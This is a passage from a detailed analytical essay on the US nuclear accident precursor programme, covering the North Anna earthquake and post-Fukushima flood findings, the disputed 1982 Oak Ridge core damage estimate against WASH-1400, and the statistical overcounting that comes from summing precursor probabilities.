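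The second reading explains more convincingly why the warnings did not come from precursor scores. At Fort Calhoun, Oconee and Daiichi, people found the danger by inspecting defences or recalculating the hazard. The precursor calculation was still useful afterwards, because it could show whether a weakness deserved urgent attention. A precursor programme could have helped at Daiichi if someone had been required to treat a new tsunami estimate as an event in its own right.

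After reviewing the Fort Calhoun case, Robles noted that no explicit rule required US operators to check whether outside information, such as a new flood study, raised a safety concern.

### North Anna and the changes after Fukushima

In August 2011, five months after the Fukushima accident, an earthquake struck the North Anna plant in Virginia with more force than its design allowed for. Both reactors lost grid power and tripped. One of the site's four emergency diesel generators then failed. According to the NRC, plant staff returned Unit 1's steam-driven feedwater pump to service from testing after 33 minutes and connected a backup diesel generator after 49. They restored grid power to all the safety equipment about nine hours after the earthquake.

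The NRC gave Unit 1 a CCDP of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 3,300. It considered the diesel failure unrelated to the earthquake. As at Catawba, the main danger was a station blackout, which the NRC's models already covered well. The NRC took the earthquake's strength as given when it calculated the score, so the score did not measure how close the plant had come to losing several systems to the shaking.

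After Fukushima, the NRC began work on stronger rules for station blackout, and operators and inspectors walked through US plants to check their flood and earthquake defences. These inspections revealed old faults that later became four precursors, as the NRC reported:

| Reactor | Weakness | Age | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginna | Floodwater could enter the battery rooms | 31 years | White |
| St. Lucie 1 | Conduits lacked flood barriers | 36 years | White |
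| Arkansas Nuclear One 1 | Inadequate external flood protection | 40 years | Yellow |
| Arkansas Nuclear One 2 | Inadequate external flood protection | 40 years | Yellow |

At Arkansas, the weak barriers were meant to protect the auxiliary building and the building that stored fuel for the emergency diesel generators, according to the NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2*. One flood could therefore have threatened both the safety equipment and its backup power.

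The programme counts at most one year of exposure, so these ratings do not measure the risk over the whole time each fault existed. If the annual flood risk at Arkansas stayed constant, the Yellow range of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ would become a range of 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻³ over 40 years. Most of that range is above the threshold for a significant precursor. During those decades, the precursor record did not include these faults.

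The NRC also set up a continuing review of new information about natural hazards. *Process for the Ongoing Assessment of Natural Hazards Information Periodic Report* (Martinez Navedo, 2025) traces this review to a recommendation made after Fukushima. The review addresses part of the gap that Robles identified, although the NRC's own staff conduct it. The Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblower disclosures, records that the NRC did not close its 2010 action letter on flooding at Oconee until June 2016 and left other external flooding issues for separate treatment.

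The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all its SPAR models in December 2017. Analysts have considered earthquakes when scoring any degraded condition since 2018, and high winds, including tornadoes and hurricanes, since 2020. They add up the risks from all the hazards in a plant's model to get one ΔCDP, though the NRC warns that the newer parts are probably less mature than the models of internal events. As of 2024, most SPAR models still lacked internal fires, internal floods or both.

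The NRC has not announced a similar addition for external floods. If a hazard is missing from a plant's model, the analyst makes a qualitative or partly numerical judgement about whether it could push the score over the threshold. For a broken pump, the analyst looks for floods or fires that would also disable the equipment that could replace it. The analyst can use recent licence applications and the operator's own risk model, which the NRC prefers. The other source is the hazard studies that operators completed in the mid-1990s. In one of these, Duke concluded that a failure of the Jocassee Dam was not a severe vulnerability.

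## The 1982 Oak Ridge estimate and its conflict with WASH-1400

In June 1982 Minarick and Kukielka estimated that US reactors had a core damage frequency of 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year from 1969 to 1979. For 100 reactors, that means one core damage accident every two to six years, whereas WASH-1400 had implied one core melt every 200 years. The new estimate was 30 to 90 times higher, and three events accounted for most of it.

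### Eleven years of event reports

The team screened abstracts of about 19,400 event reports and chose 529 for detailed review. They looked for cases in which a whole safety system had failed, two or more failures had coincided, or a plant had lost all grid power. They classified 169 of the 529 events as precursors, and called 52 of these significant because they scored roughly 1 in 1,000 or more. Human error contributed to 38 percent of the 52. The team found no sign that significant precursors were more common at older or newer plants, or at either type of reactor.

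To check the screening, the team reread a tenth of the abstracts and found four more precursors. They concluded that they had caught about 83 percent of the precursors in the files. They had also missed an event at the La Crosse plant in Wisconsin in which the core was uncovered, according to the minutes of a February 1983 meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which gives the NRC outside technical advice (ACRS, 1983).

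An event could also pass the screening but get too low a score. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse that foreshadowed Three Mile Island scored only about 1 in 1,000. When an NRC official raised this at the meeting, Minarick replied that the event report lacked adequate information about how the operators cut back the injection.

The scores also depended on a rough judgement about repairs. The team gave a failure a weight of 0.1 if operators could easily correct it from the control room, 0.5 if somebody had to go to the equipment to fix it, and 1 if it could not be fixed in the short term.

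### Rebuilding the sum

According to the ACRS minutes, the team added the scores of the 52 significant precursors and divided the total by 432, the number of reactor-years in the study. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983), a review of the Oak Ridge report, lists all 52 scores, so the calculation is easy to repeat.

| Event | Score | Contribution per reactor-year | Share of total |
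|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island 2, 1979 | 1 | 0.0023 | 52% |
| Browns Ferry 1, 1975 | 0.39 | 0.0009 | 20% |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | 0.25 | 0.0006 | 13% |
| The other 49 | 0.30 | 0.0007 | 15% |
| **Total** | **1.94** | **0.0045** | |

This matches the upper end of the published range. Without Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco make up about two-thirds of the total.

The NRC's current list of significant precursors gives nearly the same estimate. Its scores for 1969 to 1979 add up to about 1.0 without Three Mile Island, partly because the NRC rounds Rancho Seco's score up to 0.3. Counting Three Mile Island as 1 brings the total to 2.0, or 4.6 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year.

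The current list has 34 events from October 1971 to the end of 1979, while the 1982 list had 45. It leaves out Three Mile Island because that event was an actual accident. Six of the other ten missing events originally scored between 0.0009 and 0.001, just under the threshold, and had counted as significant only through rounding. The NRC does not explain why it dropped the remaining four, which scored between 0.001 and 0.002. The ten together add only about 0.01 to the sum.

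The bottom of the range is harder to reconstruct. According to the ACRS minutes, the first figure could be three times too high because the team had treated all the failures in its event trees as independent. Basin and colleagues describe the adjustment as an approximate allowance for counting events more than once. A feedwater system failure, for example, added its own score to the sum and also raised the failure rate the team used to score other events.

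The low figure is odd whatever the exact method, because multiplying it by 432 reactor-years gives 0.73 accidents, fewer than the one that had happened. The true frequency could still have been that low, since one accident in 432 reactor-years is compatible with a wide range of frequencies. But at the low end, the near misses add nothing to the count of accidents.

### The Browns Ferry fire

Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama is a boiling water reactor, the other US type, in which water boils in the reactor vessel itself. On 22 March 1975 an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the seal where cables passed through a wall. The fire spread among cables that controlled Units 1 and 2. About 20 minutes after it started, the instruments for Unit 1's emergency cooling systems began to behave strangely, and the operators soon shut the reactor down. Within minutes they lost electrical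 boards that supplied the cooling equipment. Valves on the main steam lines then closed, cutting off the steam that drove the feedwater pumps.

The operators could keep water on the core either by pumping it in against the reactor's full pressure or by opening relief valves to lower the pressure so that weaker pumps could do the job. The main high-pressure systems had failed, so at about 1:20 pm the operators opened the relief valves and used pumps from the ordinary feedwater system. The relief valves failed closed at about 6 pm. Until the staff regained control of them at 9:50 pm, the only pumps that could still inject water were the small ones that serve the control rod drives. The water dropped well below its normal level but stayed at least 1.2 metres above the top of the fuel.

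The Oak Ridge team gave the loss of high-pressure injection a probability of 1, because the main systems had failed. It gave the loss of the relief valves 0.25 and the loss of the low-pressure pumps 0.1:

1 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1) ≈ 0.33

Failure of long-term cooling, the last branch in the tree, presumably accounts for the rest of the 0.39.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's own safety organisation, used much the same tree with different numbers:

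0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0035

Its published score was no more than 0.0036, about a hundredth of Oak Ridge's. Most of the difference comes from the first number. One control rod drive pump ran throughout the fire and delivered about 100 gallons a minute. Forty minutes after shutdown, about 218 gallons a minute would have kept the core covered without lowering the pressure. Basin and colleagues point out that opening one valve on a test line would have raised the pump's output to about 225. The operators could also have connected a spare pump or borrowed one from Unit 2, but they took none of these steps.

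Oak Ridge's failure probability of 1 is hard to defend, since it gives no credit for a pump that was running. But INPO's 0.05 implies that 19 crews in 20 would improvise enough high-pressure water during a fire, and the only crew ever tested chose another method. A value of 0.5 would give a score of about 0.2 and reduce the total for all 52 events by only a tenth.

### Rancho Seco

On 20 March 1978 the Rancho Seco plant in California lost the power supply to its non-nuclear instruments, which show conditions such as the water level in the steam generators. The fault also stopped the main feedwater, and the reactor tripped. The instruments drifted and falsely showed that the steam generators had enough water, so the operators did not promptly open the auxiliary feedwater valves, and the steam generators boiled dry.

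In the 1983 NRC memo on the programme, Minogue wrote that this event arguably belonged to a class of accident that earlier risk models had not covered. The reactor also cooled too quickly at one stage, and rapid cooling under pressure can crack a reactor vessel.

Oak Ridge's score was 0.25 and INPO's was no more than 0.00036, a difference of about 700 times. They again disagreed about recovery. The feedwater valves could be opened from the control room, which would suggest a weight of 0.1 under the Oak Ridge team's own scheme, but the team used 1. That choice makes sense if the operators had no reason to open the valves, and they had none because their readings were false. INPO assumed that crews would usually find a way to restore cooling. Its score implies that they would fail less than once in 2,700 such events, which is very optimistic for crews relying on a false water level reading.

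### How the report was received

Robert Bernero, who ran the NRC division responsible for the study, briefed the agency's five commissioners on 21 July 1982 and said the report had come out "with a little bit of excitement". According to the transcript, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Discussion of ORNL Report, "Potential Precursors to Severe Core Damage"* (1982), commissioners asked who had done the work and who would check it. Both authors worked for Science Applications, a contractor with offices at Oak Ridge. Bernero said that Norman Rasmussen, who had directed WASH-1400, had looked at a draft, and that he was arranging outside reviews. A memo written the next day, Chilk (1982), *Staff Requirements*, records the chairman's request to hear the results of the peer review.

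In August the NRC sent a summary to the boards hearing licence cases for new reactors. The covering memo (Purple 1982, *Board Notification*) says that the estimate was a contractor's assessment, not an NRC position, and that changes the NRC had already required should mitigate about 85 percent of the risk. Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco together make up 85 percent of the sum, so the NRC seems to have assumed that it had almost completely fixed all three problems.

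INPO published its review, INPO 82-025, in September and concluded that the Oak Ridge figure was 30 times too high. Its reviewers thought that the event trees left out useful equipment, that the team gave operators too little credit for improvising, and that some of the failures were only partial. At Davis-Besse in December 1977, for instance, both auxiliary feedwater pumps lost speed control during a test. Oak Ridge scored this at 0.025, but INPO objected that the pumps had started and could still have done their job.

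Minogue disputes the factor of 30 in his memo. INPO had apparently left out Three Mile Island and compared the sums of the remaining scores. It had also spread the accident over about 1,500 reactor-years of operation in the non-communist world, without looking for precursors in the extra years. When the NRC compared the two sets of scores on the same basis, they differed by only a factor of four to seven. INPO's scores then gave a core damage frequency of 7.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is still 15 times the WASH-1400 estimate.

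The February 1983 "independent" review by Basin and colleagues was less independent than its title suggests, because they worked for the same company as the authors. They wrote it to address the company's concern about the criticism. Even so, they did not defend the frequency estimate. They considered the screening and ranking reasonable but thought the frequency should serve only as a "semi-quantitative indicator" of past performance. They saw no real meaning in comparing it with the result of a single risk assessment.

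In the report's preface, William Cottrell, the responsible director at Oak Ridge, wrote that the estimate could be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of 10 to 100. Dividing the published range by 100 gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, slightly below the WASH-1400 estimate. Cottrell therefore thought it quite likely that the two studies did not differ significantly. In the foreword, Bernero listed further problems, such as incomplete event reports and generic event trees, and wrote that the full meaning of the calculation was "not clear".

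After the reviews, the contractors lowered their estimate to between 1.3 × 10⁻³ and 3.5 × 10⁻³. The NRC kept the programme but ranked its uses. Finding important accident sequences came first, and checking risk models for omissions second. Estimating core-damage frequency came last, because Minogue considered it the least reliable result.

### Why the two estimates differed

Some of the gap could arise because the Oak Ridge team counted severe core damage, while WASH-1400 counted core melt. Duke Power, which operated several of the plants in the study, estimated this difference at about a factor of ten. That factor cannot apply to Three Mile Island, the largest item in the sum, because about half of the core there melted. The team also adapted its event trees from WASH-1400, so the two studies would often have counted the same sequences for the other events.

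Changes at the plants after 1979 explain even less of the disagreement. WASH-1400, published in 1975, and the Oak Ridge estimate both described the same generation of reactors as they were before Three Mile Island. The later changes were a good reason not to use the Oak Ridge figure as a forecast, and the authors had warned against doing so.

The generic event trees caused errors. Dairyland Power, which operated La Crosse, complained that the team had misunderstood the plant's cooling systems. Oak Ridge agreed and cut the score of one event from 0.018 to about 0.00012. Correcting mistakes like this could have lowered the total only slightly, since all the events outside the top three made up 15 percent of it.

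The estimated reliability of auxiliary feedwater systems varied by up to a factor of 100 from plant to plant. If one plant in ten were 100 times as dangerous as the rest, the average accident frequency would be about 11 times that of a typical plant. For this reason, an NRC office thought the Oak Ridge figure described the worst plants better than the average one. But the national accident rate depends on the average, so a high figure caused by a few bad plants would still be correct.

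Recovery credit matters more. With INPO's scores, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco contribute almost nothing to the sum. Three Mile Island still contributes because its operators failed to recover in time, and it alone gives 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, 46 times WASH-1400's figure.

The remaining possibility is that Three Mile Island was bad luck. If WASH-1400 was right, one accident was surprising but not impossible. Its central estimate implies about a 2 percent chance of at least one core melt in 432 reactor-years and about a 7 percent chance in INPO's 1,500 reactor-years. At the top of its stated uncertainty range, where the frequency is five times higher, the chance in 432 reactor-years is about 10 percent.

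The near misses make luck a less plausible explanation if their scores are roughly right. The Browns Ferry fire was scored at a 39 percent chance of core damage. If such events happened more than once in 7,800 reactor-years, they alone would exceed WASH-1400's frequency for all accidents. For events like Rancho Seco, the limit is once in 5,000 reactor-years. Both happened within 432 reactor-years, along with an actual accident. The argument fails with INPO's scores, because a fire like the one at Browns Ferry could then happen every 72 reactor-years without contradicting WASH-1400.

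The final possibility is that WASH-1400 was too optimistic. One test that does not rely on the three big scores is to compare the failure rates in the Oak Ridge team's event trees with those in WASH-1400. The team found that most were within a factor of ten and called this reasonable agreement. That is a loose standard, because analysts multiply these rates together. If two steps in a sequence are each six times as likely as assumed, the sequence is 36 times as likely.

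Some of the differences were large. Bernero told the commissioners that small coolant leaks had been about ten times as frequent as WASH-1400 assumed. The Oak Ridge team estimated that auxiliary feedwater failed 1 time in 900, compared with 1 in 27,000 in WASH-1400. The industry's own estimate, from INPO, was 1 in 4,700, still about six times the WASH-1400 rate. The Oak Ridge figure rests on only eight failures, two of them at Three Mile Island and Rancho Seco, but more than half occurred at plants with systems that the NRC had rated as fairly reliable.

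The NRC put both sets of failure rates into ordinary event trees for pressurized water reactors, leaving out the combinations of failures that had occurred. The results appear below with the other estimates Minogue reported.

| Basis of estimate | Frequency per reactor-year | Multiple of WASH-1400 |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, as published in 1982 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 34 to 90 |
| Oak Ridge, revised after review | 1.3 × 10⁻³ to 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 26 to 70 |
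| Same events, INPO's scores | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 15 |
| Ordinary event trees, Oak Ridge failure rates | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 13 |
| Average of risk assessments published by early 1983 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 |
| Ordinary event trees, INPO failure rates | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| WASH-1400 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |

Every figure in the table is higher than WASH-1400's, including those based on the industry's assumptions. The newer risk assessments are especially informative because their analysts used the same general method as WASH-1400 and still got an average six times higher. WASH-1400's estimate was probably too low by a factor of between 3 and 13. An error of that size would account for most of the 49 smaller events but not for the whole Oak Ridge figure.

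The rest of the gap comes from the three large events. NRC staff objected that giving Three Mile Island a score of 1 biased the estimate upwards, and proposed scoring it like any other precursor, by the probability of core damage partway through the accident. The ACRS generally supported the programme but found none of the proposed corrections for overcounting clearly right.

### The 1980–1981 follow-up

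For the second report, the team responded to the complaints by sending operators descriptions of the events before scoring them. More than 80 percent of the operators replied with useful information. The team also put the event trees on a computer.

Cottrell and colleagues identified 58 precursors for 1980 and 1981 and concluded that the average frequency of severe core damage had probably fallen. They could not show that every decrease in the underlying failure rates was statistically significant. Minogue gives the estimate from a 1983 draft as about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The estimates for 1969–1979 were 7 to 18 times as high. Only eight events in the draft scored above 1 in 1,000.

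Most of this drop reflects the absence of another event like Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry or Rancho Seco. Without those three, the estimate for the earlier period is about 7 × 10⁻⁴, so the like-for-like drop was closer to a factor of three. Two years without such an event are weak evidence that large events had become rarer. At the earlier rate of three in 432 reactor-years, about 70 reactors would have had a better than 1 in 3 chance of operating for two years without one.

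The number of precursors per reactor-year had hardly changed, but their scores were lower. The draft attributed this to better auxiliary feedwater systems, slightly more reliable equipment and partial credit for "feed and bleed". In this procedure, when the steam generators can no longer remove heat, operators pump water directly into the reactor and release the heat through a relief valve. The NRC had formalised it after Three Mile Island, but many plants could physically have done it before, so some of the fall in the scores came from a change in the analysis.

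Some of it was probably real. In February 1980 Crystal River 3 in Florida lost power to its non-nuclear instruments, as Rancho Seco had. A relief valve stuck open and emergency injection started. The crew at Three Mile Island had cut back the injection eleven months earlier, but the Crystal River operators, with about 70 percent of the non-nuclear instruments dead or inaccurate, decided they did not know enough to turn it off. Some 43,000 gallons of coolant spilled into the containment building. The event scored 0.005, a fiftieth of Rancho Seco's score.

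## Why adding up the probabilities can mislead

The Oak Ridge team turned its scores into a core damage frequency by adding them up and dividing by the reactor-years of operation:

core damage frequency ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …) ÷ T

Each p is the score of one precursor, and T is the number of reactor-years. Modarres (1994), in *Inferring Safety Trend From The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis Program*, credits the formula to a 1979 paper by George Apostolakis and Ali Mosleh. Most critics of the 1982 report attacked the scores. But the formula can overestimate the frequency even if every score is right, because it can count the same potential accident several times.

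### When the sum gives the right answer

Adding up the scores is sound in principle. Wheatley and colleagues start from the expected number of accidents, which is the probability of each dangerous condition multiplied by the chance that it leads to core damage, added up over all conditions. Over a long period, each condition appears in the records about as often as its probability implies, so analysts can add its score, the chance that it leads to core damage, each time it occurs. Ten occurrences of a condition with a score of 0.01 add 0.1 to the sum, which matches the 0.1 accidents they would cause on average.

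The formula is unbiased, meaning right on average, if four things are true:

- Every accident passes through exactly one scored condition on its way to core damage.
- Analysts decide what counts as that condition without looking at how much further the event went.
- Each score equals the long-run share of such events that end in core damage.
- Operators report every occurrence, and analysts score it.

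Precursor analysts deliberately depart from the first two. They score each event according to everything that failed, so the same route to core damage gets a different score at each stage, and the sum includes all the stages.

### One accident counted at several stages

A hypothetical plant has one initiating event a year and two safety systems. The second system is needed only if the first fails. Each fails 1 time in 100, independently, and core damage occurs if both fail. The true core damage frequency is therefore 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴ per year.

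An analyst scores each year's event by the usual rules, under which a failure counts as certain but a success does not.

| What happened | Probability | Score | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system works | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 |
| First fails, second works | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.000099 |
| Both fail | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| **Total** | | | **0.000298** |

The average score is almost exactly three times the true frequency. The last row alone gives the true frequency, because it counts accidents. The first two rows add the same risk again, as estimated at earlier stages.

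The analyst could avoid this by choosing one stage in advance and scoring every event that reaches it, whatever happens next. Suppose 100 such plants each run for 100 years, giving 10,000 plant-years.

| Stage counted | Expected number | Score for each | Typical sampling error | Probabilities taken from a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1% | Both systems |
| Failure of first system | 100 | 0.01 | 10% | Second system |
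| Core damage | 1 | 1 | 100% | None |

Each row gives 10⁻⁴ per year on average, and it is a mistake to add the rows together. The first is an ordinary PRA calculation, and the last is a count of accidents. Precursors are useful because the middle row has far less random error than an accident count and relies less on a model than a PRA does.

With n systems used in turn, each failing with probability p, the true frequency is pⁿ per initiating event. An event in which the first k systems fail and the next one works has probability pᵏ(1 − p) and a score of pⁿ⁻ᵏ. Their product is pⁿ(1 − p), whatever the value of k. There are n such outcomes, plus the accident itself, so the average score is:

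pⁿ × [n(1 − p) + 1] ≈ (n + 1) × pⁿ

Two reliable systems therefore give an overcount by a factor of about three, and four give a factor of about five. The overcount is larger if all the systems start at once and the operator reports every failure, because more combinations of partial failure can occur. The average score is then pⁿ(2 − p)ⁿ, which is about four times the true frequency for two systems and 16 times for four.

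A scoring threshold reduces the problem by removing the mildest events. In the toy plant, a threshold of 0.001 excludes the years in which the first system works, and the overcount falls from three to two. The Oak Ridge team used a threshold of about this size for its 1982 sum. With today's threshold of 10⁻⁶ and systems that each fail 1 time in 100, only events that score 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² or 1 can count, so the overcount can't exceed about four however many systems the plant has. If each system fails 1 time in 10, seven different scores can count, and the limit rises to about seven.

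Excluding events that score below a threshold can't make the sum too low on average if the scores are right and the reports are complete, because actual accidents are always counted. But over a few decades without an accident, the sum could well be too low.

### A fault counted alone and within an accident

Degraded conditions add another kind of double counting. Suppose a diesel generator is broken for a tenth of a year at a plant that loses grid power once in ten years. The chance of losing the grid during that time is 1 in 100, and if that happens, the chance of core damage is 1 in 500. Ignoring the small risk that would exist without the fault, the added probability of core damage is 0.01 × 0.002, or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

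On average, 99 out of 100 such faults pass without a loss of power, and each gets that score. The other coincides with a loss of power and gets a CCDP of 0.002. The scores add up to about 0.004, but the expected number of accidents is only 0.002. The NRC's rule of keeping the higher score when both apply does not prevent this double counting, because the scores for the 99 uneventful faults already include the chance of a loss of power.

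Analysts could account for the whole risk either by scoring every initiating event or by tracking the plant's core damage frequency from day to day as equipment breaks and returns to service. The precursor sum contains part of each calculation.

### Failure rates taken from the same events

The Oak Ridge team also used the same records twice, first to estimate failure probabilities and then to score events with those probabilities. According to the NRC's *RPA Meeting Minutes* (1983), failures that were hard to repair counted more in the estimates, so the worst events raised the scores of other events the most.

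The effect on the 1982 total was probably small. Two of the eight auxiliary feedwater failures the team used in its estimate occurred at Three Mile Island and Rancho Seco. If all eight had equal weight, leaving out those two would reduce the estimated failure probability by a quarter. But the 49 smaller events made up only 15 percent of the total. Even if all of them depended on auxiliary feedwater, the total would fall by less than 4 percent.

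Reusing data can matter more if a sequence contains the same estimated probability twice. Suppose analysts estimate a system's failure probability p from d demands, then square the estimate to get the probability that two identical, independent systems both fail. The average result is p² + p(1 − p)/d. With p at 0.01 and 100 demands, this is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the correct value. With 10,000 demands, the average is about 1 percent too high.

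### Events that add nothing

Other errors make the sum too low. An event scores zero if the model omits its route to core damage, as happened with many flood and earthquake weaknesses before Fukushima. Accidents during shutdown were another gap. Taylor, the NRC's executive director, told the agency's chairman in an April 1992 memo that analysts had only recently begun to evaluate them (*Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*).

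Analysts also set aside many events as too difficult to model. Sattison reports that the 1990 precursor study listed 28 precursors and 53 other events that were potentially significant but "impractical" to analyse or lacked enough information. In 1992 there were 27 precursors and 51 of these other events. The unscored events added nothing to the sum. Most may have been minor, but a single event scored at 0.01 would have more than doubled the 1990 total of about 0.004.

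These omissions do not reliably cancel the overcount, because the size of the overcount depends on how many stages of known accidents appear in the records, not on what the models and analysts left out.

### Unlike plants in one average

Dividing the summed probabilities by the reactor-years of all US plants gives a fleet average, which may describe few individual plants. The NRC (1999) observed that boiling water reactors had historically produced fewer precursors than expected from their share of the fleet. Plant risk studies also generally estimated lower core damage frequencies for them, because they have more ways to inject water and can lower their pressure more easily.

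Wheatley and colleagues defend pooling because most existing reactors belong to the same generation, come from a few vendors and face similar dangers, and because a single plant has too few events for its own estimate. These are good reasons to pool event counts when estimating a fleet average. Pooling failure probabilities before multiplying them is riskier, even for this purpose.

Suppose each of the two systems fails 1 time in 10 at a tenth of the toy plants and 1 time in 1,000 at the rest. The less reliable plants have a core damage frequency of 0.01 per year, so the average across all plants is about 0.001. An analyst who pools the data finds an average failure probability of 0.0109 and uses it to score events at every plant. In years without an accident, the scores average about 0.00023 per plant, less than a quarter of the true frequency. They are too low, despite the overcount, because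 the pooled probability doesn't reflect that the two failures tend to occur at the same plants.

### A total that rests on a few events

A few large scores usually dominate the sum. Taylor reported that the Browns Ferry fire accounted for 93 percent of the total for 1975 and Rancho Seco for 86 percent of the total for 1978. Three Mile Island accounted for nearly all of the 1979 total, although analysts found 34 precursors that year. That total was 1.05, which is too large to be a probability, but it could be an expected number of accidents if the scores did not overlap.

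Taylor also pointed out that many small contributions can produce the same sum as one or two large ones. Ten events at 0.001 add up to the same total as one at 0.01, but the ten may point to a common fault that needs fixing everywhere, while the single event may reflect a rare combination of circumstances at one plant.

The sum is statistically unstable because large scores dominate it. Wheatley and colleagues assume that the number of precursors follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent events that occur at a steady rate) and that each score is drawn independently. Under these assumptions, the standard error of the sum is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared scores. For the 1982 total of 1.94, the standard error is about 1.1, more than half the total, and most of it comes from Three Mile Island. This figure covers only random variation, not errors in the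 scores.

The problem persisted after the 1970s, although the scores were much lower. In Modarres's data for 1984 to 1991, a third of the total comes from 1985 alone.

### How much the overcount matters

According to Modarres, Rubenstein first described the overestimate in 1985. Roger Cooke, Louis Goossens and colleagues at Delft in the Netherlands described it again in a 1987 study of whether the chemical industry could use precursor analysis. Lee Abramson of the NRC later proposed ways to remove the overestimate.

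Modarres accepted that the formula was biased but considered the bias negligible compared with the errors in the scores, which came from event trees that were too generic and not detailed enough. This is only partly convincing, because an overcount by a factor of two or three is hardly negligible, even if it is smaller than the factor of four to seven between Oak Ridge's combined scores and the industry's. The bias also always raises the estimate, whereas errors in individual scores can partly cancel.

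The bias is difficult to measure in real data because nobody knows the true core-damage frequency. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a 1998 conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares the simple sum with three alternatives, proposed by Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson, using US precursors from 1990 to 1993. This comparison can show how much the choice of formula matters, but not which formula is closest to the truth.

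Simulation avoids this difficulty because the researchers set the true frequency. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, used simulated data to test several of the proposed formulas. A formula that does well in such a test handles the counting problem, at least for accidents like the simulated ones. It may still give poor estimates for real events if the scores are wrong or the model leaves out important sequences.

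### Multiplying instead of adding

One way to avoid the overcount is to fix the stage, as in the second toy table. Lewis (1984), in *Precursors in Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, took this approach. Harold Lewis, who had led the 1978 review of WASH-1400, divided the problem into two factors:

probability of core melt = probability of a precursor × probability that the remaining defences fail

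He took his starting estimates from a simplified version of WASH-1400 and updated them using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The evidence was the number of precursors and the absence of a core melt. Under reasonable assumptions, the estimated probability of a melt fell by a factor of two to four.

The Oak Ridge estimate had moved in the opposite direction, partly because every precursor adds to the sum. In Lewis's model, a precursor that does not lead to a core melt is also evidence that the remaining defences work.

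In an invented example, analysts initially expect 1 precursor in 100 to end in a melt, and they give that belief the same weight as having seen one melt in 100 precursors. They then observe 150 more precursors and no melt. Their new estimate is 1 in 250, a decrease by a factor of 2.5. If one of the 150 had ended in a melt, the estimate would be 2 in 250, and most of the decrease would disappear. That difference matters because Lewis treated the record as free of melts, although it included Three Mile Island. He presented the model only as an illustration.

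Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRCs Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, also show that the sum overestimates the rate of severe core damage. They propose a Bayesian method that uses successes as well as failures. A simple version of this idea estimates a system's failure probability as:

(a + f) ÷ (a + b + d)

Here f is the number of failures in d demands, and a and b are the numbers of failures and successes that the analyst's prior knowledge is equivalent to. The core damage frequency is then the rate of initiating events multiplied by the estimated failure probability of each system.

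In the 10,000 toy plant-years, a typical record has 10,000 initiating events and 100 failures of the first system, so the second system is needed 100 times, and it fails once. If the analyst's prior knowledge of each system is equivalent to one failure and 99 successes, both estimated failure probabilities are 0.01 and the frequency is 10⁻⁴, which is correct. Adding up the precursor scores for the same record gives 2.98 × 10⁻⁴. The results differ because the Bayesian calculation uses each demand once, as evidence about one system. When a diesel runs on demand, as one did at Catawba, its estimated failure probability falls slightly.

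Johnson and Rasmuson also define a retrospective measure, the probability that at least one core damage accident would have occurred during a given period. If accidents occur independently at a rate λ, this probability over T reactor-years is 1 − e^(−λT), which cannot exceed 1. For example, if the expected number of accidents is 1.05, the probability of at least one is 65 percent.

The method still depends on knowing which systems matter and how their failures are related. A safety system may be more likely to fail in an accident than in normal conditions. The high-pressure pumps at Davis-Besse, for example, could pass any number of tests with clean water and still fail in an accident. But information about one failure probability still helps in estimating the other. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) therefore calls for a joint prior distribution, which describes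 both probabilities and the link between them. A copula is a function that builds such a distribution from separate ones.

### Modelling the spread of scores

Modarres proposed two other models in 1994. The first treats the number of precursors as a Poisson variable and fits a lognormal curve to their scores, cut off at 10⁻⁶ and 1. With E as the number of precursors in a given period, the probability of core damage (CD) is:

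Pr(CD) = Σ Pr(E = i) × Pr(CD | E = i)

where the sum runs over the possible values of i.

Bias still seems to be a concern in this model, although Modarres wrote that it no longer was. For small probabilities, the result is the rate of precursors multiplied by their average score. With N precursors in T reactor-years, this is (N ÷ T) × (sum of scores ÷ N), which simplifies to the original formula. In his data for 1984 to 1991, there were 242 precursors in 809 reactor-years, with a total score of 0.0512. Dividing the total by the reactor-years gives 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, about the same as the 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ he reports for the two methods. The model does add an uncertainty range, which turned out to be wide.

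The second model comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the chance of a great earthquake from records of smaller ones. If precursors occur at a rate μ, and H(p) is the share of them that score p or less, the probability that none scores above p in t reactor-years is:

exp{−μt[1 − H(p)]}

For example, at 0.3 precursors per reactor-year, 100 reactors produce about 30 a year. If 1 in 1,000 of these scores above 0.01, a given year has a 97 percent chance of having none that high. Core damage corresponds to a score of 1, so the analyst has to extend the curve to the top of the scale.

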